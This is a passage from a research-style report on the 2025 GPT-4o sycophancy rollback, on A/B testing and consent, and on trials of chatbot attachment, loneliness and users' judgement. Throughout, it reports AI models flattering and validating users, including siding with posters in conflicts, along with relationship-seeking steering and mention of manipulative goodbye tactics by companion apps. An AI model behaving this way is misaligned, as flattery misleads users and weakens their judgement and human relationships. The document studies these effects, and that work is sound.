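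Employees gave the New York Times a simpler explanation. They said teams had examined what went into HH and found that the problem came from giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This is compatible with the account of 2 May, because giving those exchanges more weight is one way to weaken the influence of everything else. But the employees presented as a discovery what OpenAI had called an early assessment, and the newspaper doesn't describe how the teams reached their conclusion. The obvious check would be to retrain HH without the thumbs signal, change nothing else, and compare the two models' sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison in either account.

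GG weakens the case that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused the sycophancy. If OpenAI first used these ratings as a reward signal in the April update, they can't have made the March version sycophantic. But it is unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's post of 29 April describes the ratings as part of how it ordinarily teaches its models.

Another kind of user feedback may account for GG. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. In these comparisons too, the person who asked the question judged the answer. The newspaper doesn't say which updates used the data or whether anyone measured sycophancy before and after. So the evidence that training on users' approval made GPT-4o more sycophantic is stronger than the evidence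 that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular did. Both rest on statements by the company and its staff, without published measurements.

### Why an A/B test can approve a harmful version

An A/B test compares averages of whatever the company chooses to measure. OpenAI measured approval and use, so a version that did well on both would come out ahead even if it gave worse advice. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

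Users can also tire of a style they liked at first. Fortune quoted a comment at the time that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. A short test might end before they tire of it. An average can also hide disagreement among users. Jang said that some users found the new personality creative and even inspiring, while others found it cringeworthy. The rollback followed complaints from OpenAI's most vocal users, so it doesn't show that most people disliked HH.

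Rare harm is hard to detect statistically. Suppose a company puts 50,000 users on the old version and 50,000 on the new one. The new version raises the share who return the next day from 50% to 51%, and the rate of some serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000. These figures are invented and are not an estimate of how much harm HH did.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
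|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 25,000 | 25,500 | about 0.2% |
| Users who suffer the harm | 5 | 10 | about 30% |

The last figure comes from treating each of the 15 cases as a coin toss. If the two versions were equally harmful, each case would be as likely to turn up in one group as in the other, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5, in either direction, is

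$$2 \times \frac{1}{2^{15}} \sum_{j=10}^{15} \binom{15}{j} = \frac{9888}{32768} \approx 0.30$$

The sum counts the ways in which ten or more of the 15 cases can fall in the new version's group, and the factor of 2 accounts for ten or more falling in the other group. An analyst who saw 10 cases with the new version and 5 with the old would have little reason to stop the launch, even though the danger has doubled in this example. The gain in return visits would look almost certain, although it is much smaller in relative terms.

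A larger test would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0003}{0.0001^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

users, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of harm, 1.96 corresponds to the threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so both groups together would have made up less than 0.1% of them. Such a test would itself expose people to the harm, with about 24 extra cases expected in the new version's group. But releasing the version to all 500 million without noticing the problem would, at the same rates, produce about 50,000.

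Even a test on millions of users can't show a difference in a harm that nobody records. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A harm that takes weeks to develop could also appear after the test has ended. OpenAI did not say how many people had tried HH before its release or for how long. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. Those records might eventually supply this information.

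### Consent to live testing

The users in the A/B test were the first members of the public to use HH. Neither they nor the people who received it on release could know how it would affect them, because OpenAI didn't know either. OpenAI doesn't mention in its accounts that users agreed to take part. It later announced a plan to add an "opt-in" phase to some tests, which suggests that the existing ones were not opt-in. Users may have accepted general terms that allow testing, but they couldn't have learned from those terms that a new version would agree with them more readily than the previous one.

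There is a reasonable defence of testing changes without asking users each time. A company that changes its product often can't seek permission for every change, and people who know what is being compared may react differently. It would also be odd to object to a limited test but accept an immediate release to everyone, which exposes more people and may leave no group on the old version for comparison.

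This defence is convincing for a menu's layout but weaker for a change in how a chatbot responds to someone who is frightened or thinking of stopping their medication. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus. Yet in August 2025, as Dai and colleagues note, Altman wrote that the company had been closely tracking such use "for the past year or so". If so, OpenAI had reason to expect before April that some of the people in its tests would rely on the chatbot emotionally.

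OpenAI had recently handled similar exposure differently. In late 2024, for its first study of emotional wellbeing, it worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those participants had signed up for a study designed to detect harm, whereas people in the A/B test had not signed up for a study and nobody was checking whether they were harmed.

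People can consent to unknown risks, as volunteers in early drug trials do. Those volunteers know that the risks are unknown, they can leave, and someone monitors them and can stop the trial. OpenAI could have offered something similar by describing the change plainly, letting users stay on the old version, and checking users of both versions for distress. The company could evidently have kept the old version available, since it restored GG for everyone within about a day.

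An opt-in phase only partly answers the objection. Volunteers for an unfinished chatbot are likely to be enthusiasts, and their reactions may be of little use in predicting how people who come to ChatGPT lonely or unwell will react. After the volunteers approve a version, the company still releases it to hundreds of millions of people who did not volunteer.

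## Trials and surveys of attachment, loneliness and wellbeing, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covered users' mood and social lives, which its A/B tests did not. Other researchers have since followed chatbot users for two weeks to a year. Their studies mainly concern the last of the four claims in the causal case, that a chatbot's behaviour changes people. None compared a chatbot trained on approval with one trained differently, so even clear evidence of harm would not show that training on ratings caused it.

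### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on 981 adults who used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for 28 days. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice with instructions to be more responsive and expressive. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants chose their own topics, some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people.

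Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness (the feeling of being isolated), socialising (contact with family and friends), emotional dependence (which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal compared with open-ended conversation | Longer daily use |
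|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | +0.03 (not significant) | no significant difference reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The figures are regression coefficients, adjusted for each person's earlier score. The first two columns compare randomly assigned groups, and all the differences are small. The last column is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk.

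On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and socialised slightly less. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they would have missed any changes in the first few days.

Even the comparison between voice and text is not purely randomised. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average and those with text for 4.4, and Fang and colleagues adjusted for this difference. In a simple model, the full effect of giving someone a voice chatbot is

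$$\text{total effect} = \tau + \delta\,\Delta T$$

where $\tau$ is the effect of voice at equal time, $\Delta T$ is the extra time that voice leads people to spend, and $\delta$ is the effect of each extra minute. The table gives estimates of $\tau$. If extra minutes do harm, the total effect is less favourable than the table suggests. The adjustment can also compare different kinds of people, since someone who spends six minutes a day typing to a chatbot may be a keener user than someone who spends six minutes with a voice that most people enjoy.

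When Fang and colleagues let the effect of voice vary with time spent using the chatbot, its advantages over text faded with longer use. At high use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. This may be why the New York Times reported that voice made no difference.

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on any topic they liked, so confiding in a chatbot does not always make people feel they need it. However, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 981 people in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* and found that daily conversations shifted their preferences for whom to confide in towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. In separate experiments, five minutes of emotional support from an AI made people more willing to choose one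 again, even if they had originally asked for a human listener.

### The heaviest users

Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. In OpenAI's companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) sorted the participants into ten groups by total time. The groups that used it most had significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use.

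Heavy use could cause these changes or be a symptom of something else. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot more, as we would expect if isolation leads to heavy use, but that correlation was weak (−0.09). Time spent using the chatbot was more strongly correlated with later change in socialising (−0.22). Squaring that correlation gives about 0.05, so time spent accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in that change.

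Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain why heavy users were lonelier at the end. But a break-up or job loss during the month could both isolate someone and lead them to talk to a chatbot more, and the adjustment can't rule that out.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who chat for hours. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study, and people who found the chatbot upsetting or tedious may have dropped out.

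To study heavier use, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, looking for emotional signs such as affectionate language or requests for support. They compared a random sample of people who used the voice mode with people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Even in the heavy group, most people rarely or never showed a given sign, but a small number showed such signs in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most heavy users' conversations became less emotional or stayed about the same, while a minority's became more emotional.

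The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. On the platform, most emotional signs were between three and ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose their mode, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made users more emotional. Because of this self-selection, someone who had only the platform data could have wrongly concluded that voice caused the difference.

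### A dial for relationship-seeking behaviour

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. The team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They modified Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, so that they could turn its relationship-seeking behaviour up or down.

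As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, that would make replies more relationship-seeking when added at the model's 31st layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

$h$ is the original activations, $h'$ the altered ones, $v$ the steering vector and $\lambda$ the steering strength. When $\lambda$ is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is very warm and may simulate emotion or claim to have lived experiences, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

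To find $v$, the team collected about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply $r_T$ and a reserved reply $r_O$ to the same message $q$. They left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only $v$, so as to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_T \mid q,\, dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid q)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_O \mid q,\, dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

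In this formula, $\pi(r \mid q)$ is the probability that the ordinary model gives reply $r$, and $\pi(r \mid q, dv)$ is the probability after adding $dv$ to the activations. The number $d$ is randomly 1 or −1, and $\beta$, set at 0.1, controls how far the vector may move the model. When $d$ is 1, the quantity gets smaller as the vector makes the warm reply more likely and the reserved one less likely. When $d$ is −1, the procedure subtracts the same vector and favours the reserved reply.

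Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them in conversation. In simulations where the user asked the model to change its manner, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

Turning up the dial also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the two main trials. The trials therefore can't fully separate the effects of a friendly manner from those of flattery.

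The main trials included 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 joined a trial with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the dial setting (one of five, from −1 to +1), the topic (emotional matters or UK policy), and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to daily or single sessions, so comparisons between the two trials are weaker evidence.

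### Liking fell while attachment grew

Over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the reserved ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but not more helpful. A moderate setting of 0.5 appealed most, while the maximum put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI judge score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, not far from the most appealing one.

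Participants found the relationship-seeking versions less appealing as the month went on, but showed increasing signs of attachment to them. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a measure the researchers call separation distress. Those with relationship-seeking versions scored six points higher. Scores rose in every group by about two points a week, and faster at higher dial settings. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so part of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending rather than a steadily growing need.

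Other measures of attachment did not all rise. Participants felt better understood by the relationship-seeking versions, but this feeling weakened over the month, and faster at higher settings. Those who had used these versions also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. This effect did not appear among people who had only one session.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to reserved ones, and some may just have been polite.

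Kirk and colleagues then classified people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress had risen or fallen. About 23% liked it less but missed it more, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming, though this is a statistical category rather than a clinical finding. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a reserved one, one more fits this pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. When the conversations were also emotional, the estimate was one in 11.

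Despite this, the dial had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Participants' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the relationship-seeking and reserved versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. These results make an average effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few people. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this effect shrank over the month.

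The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, but did not harm them directly. That interpretation relies on the comparison with people who had only one session, which was not randomised.

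Emotional topics also increased reliance on the chatbot, by 8.6 points. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics reduced dependence, but the two trials used different comparison groups and measures. In the MIT trial, people in the comparison group chose their own topics, which may have been personal too. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and people debating government policy get little advice they could act on.

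The relationship-seeking versions also led participants to see their chatbot as more like a friend, by 14.5 points on a scale from tool to friend. They raised participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points, although most still thought AI systems are not conscious. A single session didn't change this belief. Because participants were randomly assigned, their own interests are unlikely to explain a difference between groups, though Blake Lemoine's interests could explain his conclusion about LaMDA.

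### Why first-session ratings overstate lasting approval

People who compare replies for preference data usually judge short exchanges, before any novelty has worn off. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions led by 11 points for how engaging people found them. They then lost about 0.17 points per session, while the reserved versions gained 0.19 as people warmed to them. In session $t$, the lead was therefore roughly

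$$L(t) \approx 11 - 0.36\,(t-1)$$

By session 20 the advantage had fallen to about 4 points, so a developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated it almost threefold.

Longer testing might not have changed the developer's choice, because the friendlier versions were still ahead at the end. Their lead would disappear around session 32 if the trend continued in a straight line, but nobody knows whether it would.

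Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, and people can want more of something without liking it more, as in addiction. Satisfaction ratings are closer to a measure of liking, while return visits are closer to one of wanting. A company that replaced early ratings with return visits could therefore end up rewarding a chatbot that people want to use more even though they enjoy it less.

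### A year on Character.AI, and a survey of young people

Four weeks may be too short for a chatbot to change someone's social life. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional or user-made characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how much chatbots had become part of participants' daily lives, whether participants used them for companionship, and how much they confided in the chatbots.

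People who used chatbots intensively at the start of the study tended to confide in them more and use them more for companionship a year later. Those who were still heavily involved at follow-up reported lower wellbeing. Early involvement had no direct link with later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for involvement at follow-up.

Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots affect wellbeing by reducing human contact. A person one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time went with wellbeing about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed path:

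$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

So even a large difference in chatbot use was associated with only a slight difference in wellbeing through in-person time. The researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and wellbeing, so someone could instead have lost touch with friends, felt worse, and then turned to Character.AI.

The survey lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on the recruitment site. The most intensive users were also less likely to return, as were people with higher wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction for these differences, but it may not remove the effect of factors they did not measure.

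*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a much larger survey from November 2026, in which Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but here too the researchers warned that they could not tell why.

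Most young people who use AI companions have at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had one, and even if the other 7% all used an AI companion, almost four in five companion users would still have one.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbot use makes people lonely by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned some to stop for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether participants were still sending messages to ChatGPT.

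Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who stopped for two weeks than among the others. They also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more supported, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others.

The trial assigned participants at random, so it provides better evidence than the surveys do that using AI can make people lonelier. It is not conclusive, because participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to do them good. About 86% of the long-break group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, so dropout may have affected the comparison. The long-break group also said afterwards that they were using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared did not show a significant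 difference, which leaves some doubt about the group's other self-reports.

The effect of stopping was unrelated to daily use but larger among people who had had their accounts longer. If each extra minute with a chatbot made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, so this is some evidence against reading the MIT correlation as a simple effect of time spent. However, everyone in this trial had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, far more than most participants in the earlier trial.

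About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who stopped using it described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues instead. If losing this kind of contact explains the result, an accurate and unsentimental assistant could have the same effect, though flattery might make people turn to a chatbot more often.

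Chatbot use can be both a cause and a symptom of loneliness. Less sociable people used the chatbot somewhat more in the MIT trial, and people who gave up AI in this trial became less lonely. We can't tell from either result how much of heavy users' extra loneliness comes from the chatbot.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, the wellness app that never responded to a goodbye with manipulative tactics in the audit described earlier. They randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as journaling, complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation with another person.

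Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster in the group with the app. The app group also gained in positive mood, belonging and resilience, and avoided the waiting-list group's small declines in mindfulness and general flourishing. By the sixth week, the app group was ahead in positive mood by a third of a standard deviation, conventionally a small to medium effect. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, perhaps because the researchers hadn't recruited people with clinical problems.

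Comparing the app with a waiting list shows whether it does better than nothing, but not whether the chatbot was the part that helped. Students who receive a new wellness app may also expect to feel better. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and none of the gains over time would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. However, most of the wellbeing measures changed in the app's favour, and such a correction can be too severe when outcomes are closely related.

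Two of the researchers work for Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company, owns shares in it, and led the audit in which Flourish came out best. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties.

Other experiments support the idea that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. Cachia and colleagues cite laboratory research in which talking to a chatbot temporarily eased loneliness, and De Freitas and three colleagues published the article *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* in 2026.

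There is less evidence of lasting relief. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were found to be more habit-forming, which is a reason not to assume that AI companions are unusually addictive. But the trial was small. With about 90 people in each group and no adjustment for starting scores, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found during their two-week break.

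The most serious benefit that users report is being kept from suicide. In the survey of Replika users mentioned earlier, which Maples and colleagues published in 2024, about 3% said the app had done this for them. They volunteered this, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. Their accounts deserve weight because they know more about those moments than any outside observer, but they can't know what they would have done without the app. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, or people who had stopped using Replika because it made them feel worse.

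Benefit and harm can also occur in the same person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a survey in which emotional attachment to a chatbot was associated with both higher wellbeing and a less clear sense of self, a mixed result that a study measuring only one of the two would have missed.

### Comparing purpose-built apps with general chatbots

Cachia and colleagues compared Flourish, a wellness app, with a waiting list, while Fang and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT with one another. Because the comparisons differ, the trials can't show whether the app helps people more than ChatGPT does. A general chatbot might also have done better than a waiting list, and Flourish might have done no better than another chatbot.

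The amount and purpose of use also differed. Students typically spent between 5 and 20 minutes a week on Flourish, while participants in the MIT trial were asked to use the chatbot for at least 35 minutes a week. Flourish's users were undergraduates at the start of an academic year, when many people make friends anyway. The MIT participants were 40 years old on average.

ChatGPT and Flourish also differ less in behaviour than the labels suggest. Fang and colleagues' classifiers identified about 15% of ChatGPT's text messages as suggesting a social activity, and 23% as reminding the user of the value of human connection. However, Flourish builds such suggestions into a routine and rewards users for following them.

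The app more plausibly achieved its modest success by sending students towards other people. This would fit the deactivation trial, in which people who stopped using AI had more human contact and became less lonely. It would also fit the results of Kirk and colleagues, who varied the chatbot's warmth but didn't give it the task of bringing people together, and saw no change in social health. But nobody has tested this explanation directly.

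A fair test would randomly assign similar people to use a wellness app, use a general chatbot or do an activity such as word games for the same number of minutes a week, and measure their contact with others as well as their mood. To find out whether training the underlying model on users' ratings affects these outcomes, researchers would also need to compare two versions of the same app that differ only in that training.

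## Experiments on users' judgement, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 researchers began to test directly whether a chatbot's agreement makes people worse at judging their own affairs, such as who was at fault in a quarrel. The trials of attachment and loneliness did not test this. The new experiments randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable chatbots and recorded what they then believed, intended or chose.

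### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Newer models may do this less often.

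The team then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 American adults. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in a Reddit conflict and read one AI reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a modified GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version relative to the other version.

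| Outcome and scale | Imagined conflict, one reply | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right (1 to 7) | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies (1 to 7) | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence (0 to 7) | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals (0 to 7) | +0.61 | +0.45 |

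Willingness to repair is the average of participants' answers on whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. In the live chat it was about 4.4, roughly 10% lower than the 4.9 or so among people who had talked to the other version. Participants with the lower average were still typically more willing than not to make amends.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science*. They told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Sycophancy had similar effects either way, which suggests that labelling advice as AI-generated would do little to protect people. Warm, chatty replies changed people's judgement no more than neutral ones with the same content. Flattery and friendliness rose and fell together in the trials by Kirk and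 colleagues, so this result helps to separate their effects.

These participants apparently didn't recognise the sycophantic chatbot's bias, as they called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see things, so participants may have missed that view without noticing.

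These outcomes are intentions that participants reported minutes after the advice, and nobody checked who later apologised. In the live chat, nobody outside the conflicts judged them either, so some participants may have been in the right. But the sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat their actions as justified whatever they described, so its agreement was not evidence that they were.

### What counts as a neutral chatbot

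The other chatbot in the live experiment was far from neutral. Cheng and colleagues had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of 1.03 points in feeling right therefore combines two effects:

$$1.03 = (\text{rise caused by agreement}) + (\text{fall caused by criticism})$$

The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show how far either version moved people from how they would have felt without any advice. Agreement might account for the whole difference between the two versions or for hardly any of it. The sycophantic version was fairly realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, but the critical version did not resemble any ordinary product.

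Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, tried to build a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). They had GPT-4o answer without instructions to agree or disagree, then used a second pass to remove leftover validation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with the neutral version.

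This suggests that the critical chatbot produced part of the effect. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs to know how its advice compares with no advice, while a developer deciding how to train one needs to know how an agreeable version compares with a balanced version. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment comes closer to the developer's comparison, but few developers would release the chatbot it used as the alternative to the agreeable one.

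### Political opinions and paid decisions

Rathje and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that standard models had no such effect on the four divisive issues in that study. People's attitudes sometimes changed, but only when the models were explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

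Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists, tested whether chatbots change choices as well as opinions. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to give a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. Most of the decisions affected their pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes.

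The measure of interest is polarisation, the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Writing $\bar{y}$ for an average choice, in standard deviations, the effect of a chatbot is

$$\Delta = \big(\bar{y}_{\text{up}} - \bar{y}_{\text{down}}\big)_{\text{chatbot}} - \big(\bar{y}_{\text{up}} - \bar{y}_{\text{down}}\big)_{\text{no chatbot}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. The gap was 1.03 without a chatbot and 0.81 with the ordinary chatbot, so $\Delta$ was −0.22, meaning people had moved towards each other. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite.

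The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, because 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The other 38% may have taught users more, since people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own side. Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, but the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

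With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user. The gap was about 1.00, almost the same as with no chatbot, so the extra flattery cancelled nearly all of the moderating effect. The more sycophantic chatbot also made participants more certain of their choices than the ordinary chatbot did, while apparently improving their accuracy less, which is a mild form of the overconfidence that Rathje and colleagues reported.

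The experiments disagree less than they seem to. In all three, sycophancy pushes people towards their starting view, but an ordinary chatbot also supplies information, and in these decisions the information mattered more. That could easily be different in a quarrel. Few of the 30 tasks involved people's self-image, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect stronger effects where a user's identity is at stake. A user who describes a fight with a sister also chooses most of the facts the chatbot gets, so it can add less information.

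### Three weeks of advice

Each of these results comes from a single sitting. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to a sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, one that challenged users' reasoning, or none. They asked those with a chatbot to hold 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery would matter most there. The effects might be weaker for ordinary topics.

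Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of participants who used the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others. The two groups did not differ in mood.

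Researchers call a gap of this size 0.20 standard deviations, written $d = 0.20$. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.14) \approx 0.56$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the chatbots had made no difference, $P$ would be 0.50. The effect is therefore small for any one person, though it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. The researchers had also classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so it needs confirming in another trial.

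Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants with the neutral version felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic version. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers didn't directly vary how understood participants felt, so something else could have caused both changes.

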